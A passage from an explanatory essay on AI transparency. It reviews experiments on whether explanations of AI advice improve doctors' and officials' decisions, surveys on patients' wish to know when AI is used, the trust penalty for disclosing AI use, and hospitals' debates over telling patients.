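Competition can also push a company to reveal more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed users its full reasoning, and it quickly became popular. Within weeks OpenAI started to show more detailed summaries of its own models' reasoning. R1 was also free to use and cheap to run, so its visible reasoning may have had little to do with its popularity, but OpenAI evidently thought users wanted to see more.

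Users sometimes welcome a delay if they can see a reason for it. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton found that people could prefer a travel website that made them wait while it showed which airlines it was searching to one that gave identical results at once. The display made the site seem to be working harder for them. This is encouraging for designers who want to slow users down, but the display customers valued gave them no information about the quality of the results. Users could likewise prefer a chatbot that displays a summary of its reasoning, even if the summary is inaccurate.

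Large buyers have the best chance of making useful openness profitable for vendors. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to use their purchase contracts to demand the 31 facts that the American government will no longer require, and to ask for them again with every update. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist, but it could join others. In the invented market, if 40 of the 100 hospitals agreed on one standard clause and shared one team to check the answers, the open vendor would gain 20 customers and come out $100,000 a year ahead.

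## What explanations do to professionals' decisions

Hospitals that made vendors explain their software's results would presumably expect better diagnoses. In dozens of experiments, mostly with doctors, researchers have given people an AI's advice with or without an explanation. The results seem to conflict, largely because the experiments measured different outcomes.

### Accepting advice and being right

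Willingness to adopt is whether professionals tell researchers they would use a tool. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice, and accuracy is how often their final decision is correct. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice.

Professionals can make worse decisions when they accept software's advice more often. In an invented example, software advises doctors on whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, and gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

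| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| All advice accepted (out of 100) | 78 | 88 |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 + 14 = 86 | 74 + 6 = 80 |

With explanations, the doctors follow the software ten more times and make six more mistakes. For any yes-or-no question, the calculation is:

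accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Here p is the share of advice that is right, R is the share of right advice that doctors accept, and W is the share of wrong advice that they accept. In the example p is 0.8, so a one-point rise in R adds 0.8 points to accuracy, while a one-point rise in W subtracts 0.2 points.

Accuracy and overreliance can therefore rise together. If explanations had led the doctors to accept 78 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice, they would have made 88 correct diagnoses instead of 86, even though overreliance would have risen from 30% to 50%. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output, but overruled fewer of its mistakes. A hospital might accept that trade-off, unless the mistakes the radiologists failed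 to overrule were the most dangerous ones.

### What doctors say they would use

Explanations reliably increase doctors' stated willingness to adopt a tool. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten nuclear medicine radiologists from eight British institutions to judge from scans how far lung cancers had spread. For each of three patients, a radiologist gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and then saw an explanation of it. The radiologist could change the answer after the recommendation and again after the explanation. One patient's explanation was a heat map, another's was a plot of general patterns the AI had learned, and the third's was a decision tree setting out the AI's rules.

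All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt the tool with heat maps than without any explanation. Nine said the same of the plots and eight of the decision trees. But in about 30 cases, only one changed an answer after seeing an explanation. Doctors can therefore want explanations that hardly affect their decisions, though an explanation that confirms a decision may still reassure them. The study wasn't designed to measure accuracy.

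The AI was also imaginary. A consultant radiologist had prepared its recommendations and explanations from real reports, so that faults in explanation software would not distort the comparison. A hospital would have to buy software-generated explanations, which would have those faults.

When an explanation exposed bad reasoning by the supposed AI, the radiologists often blamed the explanation. One plot showed the AI relying on a crude rule about a growth's distance from the original tumour. This was useful to know, but most radiologists ranked the plots last, partly because they found them abstract. A vendor that chose explanations by such ratings could drop the ones that reveal its product's flaws.

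Pathologists have given similar answers about prostate cancer. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, showed 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg, in Germany, five kinds of heat map for a network that grades how aggressive the cancer looks. In 29 of their 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the heat maps were helpful, and in 27 that the maps made the AI more trustworthy. However, the researchers had chosen slides that the AI graded mostly correctly, and they did not compare the pathologists' own grading with and without heat maps, so the study does not show whether the maps would help a pathologist notice a mistake.

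One of the two versions of the Grad-CAM heat map was accidentally inverted, so it did not highlight the areas that mattered most to the network. Grad-CAM still ranked second of the five methods. The pathologists mostly preferred the version that worked, so they may have ignored the faulty one. Even so, a high rating is poor evidence that a map is correct.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a gap between clinicians' opinions of explanations and the results across 51 studies. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and clinicians called them useful in 20 of 22. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by deliberately including wrong advice. Explanations helped in two of these and made things worse in two. In another study, 27 eye doctors often overestimated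 how well they had understood an AI's output.

The evidence is also thin. About two-thirds of the 51 studies included ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

### Heat maps for neurosurgeons

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked each surgeon to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons first worked alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw a heat map explaining that prediction.

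| Help given | Accuracy | Correct scans out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% | 20.6 |
| AI's prediction | 87.7% | 21.9 |
| Prediction and heat map | 88.5% | 22.1 |

The AI's prediction gave each surgeon about 1.3 more correct answers. The heat map added 0.2, but this gain was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. With both, the surgeons were about as accurate as the AI alone had been in testing (88.0%).

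The surgeons did change some decisions after seeing the heat maps, but according to Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of those changes were mistaken, which partly cancelled out the good ones. Jin and Fatehi had compared 16 methods and chosen this one for how truthfully it represented the network, so inaccurate heat maps are not an obvious cause, though even a truthful map shows only which areas mattered and doesn't explain why.

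Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 16 orthopaedists in which coloured heat maps did not improve accuracy. In another study, researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand, and the clinicians were less accurate than with the simplest version.

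Some experiments report large benefits, but their designs are often weak. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a typical example, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. But they had already seen every image once, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy and much of the gain in speed. The bright patches on a heat map can also show a radiologist where to look without explaining anything.

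### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Dermatologists decide whether a mole is a melanoma partly by looking for known warning signs, such as an irregular network of pigment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to name these signs and mark where they appear. A doctor who reads "irregular network" next to an outlined area can check that area and disagree, which is much harder when an explanation only highlights part of the image without naming a sign.

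The 76 dermatologists in the study each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's answer but no explanation. They then diagnosed the same images with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas they identified and the share of harmless moles they correctly cleared, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

The gain was statistically significant but small. On 16 images, 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per doctor:

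0.028 × 16 = 0.45

Individual results also varied a lot around the average. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit.

Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the same moles twice. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, because research on radiologists suggests that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. A group of 25 tested under more controlled conditions improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, but this could have been chance. Half of the moles in the study were cancers, whereas most moles in an ordinary clinic are harmless.

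An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant gain in accuracy. The system in that experiment displayed every warning sign the network detected, including doubtful ones, while the newer system displayed only the sign detected with the highest confidence. The researchers suggest that the shorter explanation was less confusing. They had also improved the network and removed some extra tasks, so the shorter explanation may not have been the deciding factor, but the result fits the breast cancer study, in which more detail made doctors less accurate.

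Two studies of prostate scans allow a rough comparison of heat maps with explanations that use medical concepts. In the study by Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations that used medical concepts. Both groups were very small and the studies differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that medical concepts work better.

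### Reasoning from a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether the form of that prose matters in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

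The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three received output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

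| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its top choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, which is the strongest result in favour of explanations in any of these experiments. Part of this difference is because asking the model to reason step by step also made it right about one more case in 20, so the radiologists received better advice.

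Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this, and the reasoning group still did better. They then looked only at cases where the model had been equally right or wrong in every format. In these cases, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. Accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 96% with the list. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference, but the result still leaves some doubt about how much the explanation itself contributed.

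The researchers believe that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes. This is plausible when they are compared with the radiologists who saw a list of five options, who accepted most of the wrong diagnoses. Such a list may look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of other options. But the radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than that group because they received more correct advice and accepted more of it.

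They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was flawed (94%) than when it was sound (91%). They may have already known the answer, or been persuaded by the reasoning without checking it closely. The model gave this group a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, which is too few to tell which.

The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in accuracy. The AI alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help, so it is reasonable to question whether the doctors' checking improved performance. Checking may add more in a real clinic, where a radiologist can look up the patient's history or order another scan.

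### When the advice is wrong

Supporters of explanations often call them a safeguard, because a doctor who sees bad reasoning can reject the conclusion. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing problems from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heat map as an explanation.

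The researchers also deliberately biased some of the models. One, for instance, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but the clinicians mostly failed to act on it. About two-thirds had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

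The trial used written cases and simple heat maps, and today's models produce more fluent explanations, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Other experiments with heat maps had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues mention one in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added figures, did not reduce their overreliance on wrong suggestions. Another study tracked doctors' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

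Two small experiments got better results by having doctors compare possibilities. In one, 16 doctors saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten doctors saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them trust the AI to the right degree. Both designs require extra effort from the user, as did the experiment in which people had to choose a meal before seeing the AI's suggestion.

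Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples have the most consistent record. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the AI's answer, over two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not medical experts, and the experiment measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, not whether examples protected them from wrong advice. The evidence for that protection still comes from a handful of small studies.

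### The algorithm that staff could read

A model that staff could follow from the start led to worse results in a field experiment at Tapestry, the American company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop.

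For half of the decisions, the employees received a recommendation from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received one from a machine learning model that they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The researchers say the two models performed similarly. Employees accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and got better results with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that shops ran out of stock more often and sold less with the interpretable model.

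The researchers interviewed 14 people at the company to find out why. Employees who could see how a recommendation arose looked for faults in it and invented stories to explain it. Suppose a shop sold 4, 6 and then 14 handbags in three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 9.6

An employee who remembers a street festival last week might decide that the 14 was a fluke and send only five bags. If the handbag was becoming popular, the shop would run out. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. The employees understood the formula but overestimated how well they understood the shops' sales. They couldn't troubleshoot the opaque model in this way because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendations.

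They had another reason to trust it, since respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Brown reports that the researchers thought readability and the colleagues' involvement mattered together. An opaque model from an unknown vendor might have done much worse. Doctors likewise trust risk scores that a respected medical body recommends.

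Only part of this applies to public services. Officials can be as overconfident as shop planners, so a readable risk score would not necessarily lead them to better decisions. But a planner finds out within weeks whether a shop ran out of bags, while a caseworker may never learn whether a child would have been safe at home. The caseworker may also know important facts that the score leaves out, such as a violent partner having moved away. And a parent, unlike a shopper, may need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest the removal of a child. Even if staff followed an opaque score more faithfully, this would not answer the parent's objection.

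### Police officers and caseworkers

Officials often judge advice by whether they already agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendation matched the officers' professional judgement and whether it included an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched what they already thought. Explanations did not affect their trust.

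Officers will probably ignore the software when they disagree with it. This is reassuring if the software is wrong, but less so if the officer is mistaken. A force might buy software in the hope of correcting its officers' prejudices, but the officers would tend to reject the recommendations that could do so.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested for a related bias, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It found the bias among ordinary Dutch citizens but not in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The paper suggests that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. If so, learning how a real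 system had failed may have reduced the bias more than explaining each result would have, although no experiment has compared the two.

Studies of officials at work also find that they seldom follow algorithms blindly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the authorities should intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and to certain risk factors, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score.

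Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined a tool's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the tools, and few simply deferred to them. Officials may prefer to describe themselves this way, but the caseworkers' recorded discussions show a similar pattern.

None of this shows that the officials decided well. A caseworker who overrules a score may be using better information or defending a hunch, and the transcripts alone don't show which. People can also object that almost any score relies too much on the past, whether or not that is true of the case in front of them.

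### How little is known from real clinics

In most of the medical experiments, doctors judged stored images, with no patient waiting and no risk of being sued. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only four took place in real or nearly real patient care.

In one study, emergency doctors in California received an AI's reading of chest X-rays, with heat maps, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses, but in about a fifth of the responses to the original survey, doctors said that the tool had affected a decision. The doctors always received the AI's reading and the heat map together, so the study could not separate their effects.

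The other deployments were more encouraging. An explainable system for grading narrowed neck arteries during ultrasound scans was associated with better diagnoses at three centres. At six hospitals, 46 clinicians tested software that explained its assessment of pregnancy scans by pointing out anatomical landmarks and image quality. They found the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, though this result is again about opinions. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether patients became healthier, and none that followed doctors long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or stopped reading the explanations.

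The most promising explanations for specialists use terms they already work with, such as a named warning sign on a mole or a chain of medical reasoning, because specialists can compare these with the image. Heat maps have improved doctors' opinions of AI more than their diagnoses. There is much less evidence about police officers and caseworkers, and it gives little reason to expect explanations to change their minds.

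A hospital that wants explanations to protect against mistakes would have to test whether they do. It could give its own doctors a set of old cases, include some advice it knows to be wrong, and count how much of that wrong advice they accept with and without the explanations. This would take some staff time, but it would not require access to the network or agreement about what counts as a good explanation.

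## What disclosure does to public trust

A passenger in a robotaxi can see that nobody is driving, but a patient usually can't tell whether software read a scan, and a pupil may not know that a chatbot suggested a grade. Patients and pupils don't operate these systems, so they can only decide how far to trust the hospital or school that does. People who disclose that they use AI often lose some trust, although supporters of transparency generally expect openness to increase it.

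### What people say they want

Most Americans want their doctors to tell them about AI. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, of whom 72% called this extremely or very important. Their answers varied with the task:

| What the AI does | Adults who say the provider should tell them |
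| --- | --- |
| Analyses scans | 81% |
| Makes a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explains lab results | 80% |
| Takes notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Orders prescription refills | 64% |
| Schedules appointments | 56% |

Only 16% of respondents said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were unsure. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, compares this with the American Medical Association's survey, in which 72% of physicians named at least one use of AI in their practice. The figures measure different things, since a doctor who uses AI to summarise research may not use it in a particular patient's care. Even so, many patients have probably had AI used in their care without knowing it.

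In the Pew survey, 63% also wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Telling patients that AI was used doesn't give them more say unless they can also refuse its use.

For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, a small study, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva's university hospitals. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need before accepting an AI tool for each of five uses. The average rose from about 6.5 for a chatbot that informs the public to above 7.7 for software that recommends treatment. In an earlier workshop, 84% rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, more than for any other safeguard.

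Only 29 people, all volunteers, answered the first questionnaire. Most of the 31-member panel worked at the hospital, and six members represented patients, carers or parents. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by two to four points, so a rise of 1.2 points is modest. A 20-minute briefing on explanation techniques and their limits did not detectably change the ratings. The participants seem to have cared more about what could happen to the patient than about how the software worked.

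In other sectors, attitudes depend partly on who uses the system. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies and found that trust in an institution can act as a proxy for confidence in its AI. A patient may trust a diagnostic tool because they trust the health service, without knowing how accurate the tool is. Surveys made up nearly 60% of the studies, so much of this research records what people say rather than what they do when a real decision affects them.

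### Choosing between reasons and accuracy

Nearly everyone favours transparency when a survey presents it without a trade-off. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total, the last two of which added a trade-off.

In the first study, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Participants gave similar ratings whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. A later experiment varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI allocated, such as a vaccine. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when there was not enough for everyone.

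When participants had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, most strongly when stakes were high and resources scarce. They had also valued explanations most under these conditions. The two findings can be consistent, because someone who needs a scarce vaccine has good reason to want an explanation but even more reason to want the right decision.

Two citizens' juries in Britain valued explainability more in some settings than in others. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that the 18 jurors in each spent five days considering systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in health care, where a patient with a suspected stroke, for example, mainly needs the right treatment. Elsewhere they valued explainability as much or more, partly because an explanation could help people learn and improve their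 prospects, such as a rejected applicant who wants to do better next time.

Participants in both studies knew how accurate each system was, but real patients and defendants seldom do. People can't act on their preference for accuracy without published documentation or outcome data, so that preference is a poor argument for secrecy.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann, business professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found in every one that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

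Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. According to the publishing journal's summary of the experiments (OBHDP, 2025), trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A law that requires disclosure might therefore spread the loss of trust more evenly without removing it.

The researchers attribute the loss of trust to a belief that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do such work. Familiarity with AI didn't remove the effect. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

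Patients react more mildly to a label saying that AI wrote a message. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the others. Each reply had a label naming AI or the doctor as its author, or no label. Some labels were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

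Participants preferred the AI's text, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They were satisfied with 85% of the AI's replies and 76% of the doctors'. But regardless of who had written the replies, participants were satisfied with 78% of those labelled as the AI's, 82% of those labelled as the doctor's and 81% of those with no label.

On the study's five-point scale, the AI's text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points and an AI label lowered it by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the text, so one can add the two:

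labelled AI reply compared with an unlabelled doctor's reply: 0.30 − 0.09 = +0.21

A clinic that switched to AI drafts and labelled them as such could still expect slightly more satisfied patients than before. This is encouraging for openness, but the evidence comes from responses to hypothetical messages in late 2023, and the people who answered were older and better educated than those who didn't. Satisfaction with a message also differs from trust in the doctor, so the Duke and Arizona figures can't be compared directly.

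### Why silence pays

The clinic in this example would do even better by saying nothing, because it would get the full 0.30 points without having to lie. Replies with no label did about as well as replies labelled as the doctor's, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. If two clinics use the same software and only one says so, the clinic that discloses it looks worse.

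Silence carries a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI. If d is the trust lost by disclosing, e is the trust lost through exposure and q is the chance of exposure, silence costs less on average when:

q × e < d

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers students' trust in a professor by 16%, as in the grading experiment, and being found out would lower it by 32% (an invented figure). Staying silent then preserves more trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 16 ÷ 32, or one half. Students may recognise a chatbot's phrases in their feedback, but a patient has almost no way to discover that software read a scan.

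The calculation omits some of the risk to an institution. If a newspaper revealed that a hospital had sent 50,000 unlabelled AI messages, every patient might wonder about the replies they had received, including those a doctor wrote. But the managers who decided against disclosure may have left by then, whereas disclosure could lower this year's satisfaction scores, which would affect them directly. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* adds that the loss of trust from disclosure may fade as AI becomes more common, though nobody knows whether it will.

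### Explaining a refusal or a low grade

Telling people why a computer reached its answer seems to increase trust more than telling them only that a computer took part. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with two invented government decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the government explained the decision. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, and some of the benefit extended to the official who made the decision. The effects were not consistent across the two decisions.

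FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a register of replication studies, records one attempt to reproduce the results. Fang and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations again increased trust, but that access to the algorithm also affected trust. Few citizens would read the code, but some may feel reassured that an expert could.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* that any form of explanation increased citizens' trust in police software that gives the public recommendations. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort of providing an explanation, regardless of its content. If so, a police force could gain trust with an explanation that tells people nothing useful. In the predictive policing experiment, by contrast, explanations did not affect Dutch police officers'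 trust.

More information can also undo the benefit. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course whose classmates graded their essays. A statistical program, much simpler than deep learning, adjusted the grades for harsh or unreliable graders. Each learner had also graded their own essay, which showed what they expected. Kizilcec randomly assigned them to see the final grade alone, the grade with a short account of the adjustment, or both of these plus the original grades from each classmate. They then answered questions about how well they understood the grading and how fair and accurate it was, which gave a trust score from 0 to 6:

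| What the learner saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and account of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, account and classmates' original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among disappointed learners, the short account raised trust by 0.70 points, and also showing the original grades lowered it by slightly more than that. For learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kizilcec suggests that disappointed people look harder for a justification, which would explain why transparency affected only them. The extra figures may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the bad result.

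Each number in the table is based on an average of only 17 people, so the experiment can't establish how much transparency is best. The result can also be read less favorably, because the version that produced the most trust among disappointed learners left out the original peer grades. A learner who saw that one classmate had graded the essay high and another low had learned something true about the reliability of peer grading. Those grades would also be the best evidence for an appeal.

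### When people should trust a system less

Lower trust is a cost for the school or hospital, but it may be the right response to a weak system. Suppose a second examiner would agree with 90% of a teacher's marks but only 75% of a chatbot's. A pupil who thought the teacher had marked an essay, and then learns that the chatbot did, should become less confident in the mark:

(90 − 75) ÷ 90 = 17%

This is close to the 16% fall in the grading experiment. But if examiners agreed with 95% of the chatbot's marks, the pupil should become more confident, and the same fall would be a mistake. The label "marked with AI" is identical in both cases. The pupil can learn which reaction is right only from test results, so people have to guess if a school discloses AI use without them.

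Better figures on accuracy would not remove all of the penalty. A student may believe that a professor ought to read the essay, however accurate the software is, which fits Schilke and Reimann's legitimacy explanation. That student has learned something relevant about the professor's effort and can reasonably trust the professor less. A school that cared about deserved trust would therefore check whether people who had the information trusted accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, rather than whether trust went up.

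### Whether hospitals should tell patients

Hospital leaders were still arguing about disclosure in 2026. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covers a debate between the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency.

Skeptics of disclosure point out that doctors have long used templates and other shortcuts without telling patients. A notice may also worry patients needlessly. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 47% of Americans expect AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expect it to improve. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare disclosure will mean little to patients and that technical details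 and risks may overwhelm them.

In *Do Patients Need to Understand AI Before They Can Trust It?*, Gekht (2026) argues that they do not, comparing AI to the physics of an MRI scanner. Gekht is the chief clinical officer of the company Hygia and so may have a commercial interest in the answer. The comparison is a fair argument against explaining neural networks to patients, but a much weaker one against disclosing their use, because a patient inside an MRI scanner knows that it is there.

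Another argument for not telling patients about AI is that they implicitly consent to standard medical practice, so doctors need to ask only when AI decides independently or when they use it in an unusual way. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* objects that the standard rests to a significant degree on unethical uses of AI. If hospitals made AI routine without telling patients, its routine use is hardly evidence that patients agreed to it.

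UC San Diego Health decided to tell patients when it uses AI to help write messages to them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that the health system's AI committee considered how AI compares with other shortcuts and whether disclosure might worry people, and concluded that transparency was necessary. The messages state that part of the text was "generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. Cavalier and colleagues also favor disclosure, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and that hiding it would worsen an already unequal relationship.

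Leaders who call for transparency don't always mean disclosure to the public. The summary of a round table published by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) describes transparency as a prerequisite for successful deployment, but mainly so that frontline clinicians can judge a tool's limits. A hospital could meet that requirement without telling patients anything. The physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had similar priorities.

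Doctors may be overestimating how badly patients would react. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Gallup poll which found that patients are more open to AI in decisions about their care than providers assume, as long as a human oversees it. This gives hospitals an incentive to emphasise the doctor and play down the software. When the Duke researchers asked participants to rank five possible notices, the most popular said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That notice would falsely reassure patients if the software wrote the draft and the doctor only skimmed it.

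A hospital can set different disclosure rules for different uses of AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces a framework by Michelle Mello and colleagues for deciding what to tell patients. Cavalier and colleagues suggest letting each patient choose whether to receive notices about AI use, though they admit this would be difficult in practice. A hospital could also reasonably consider what the patient could do with the information. Someone who knows that software drafted a message about a medicine can ring the clinic to confirm the dose, but a patient has little to check when software has only booked the appointment.

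## What happened where transparency was required

Legislators write one disclosure rule for thousands of hospitals, companies or police forces, so they have to guess what people will do with the information, whereas a hospital that sets its own rules can ask its patients. A compulsory rule changes what happens to people only if the organisations comply, the information is true and useful, and somebody reads it and makes a different decision because of it.

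If any step fails, the rule changes nothing, so the chances multiply. Let c be the share of AI tools whose makers comply, u the share of their reports that are true and useful, r the share of useful reports that somebody reads, and d the share of those that change a decision:

share of tools for which a decision changes = c × u × r × d

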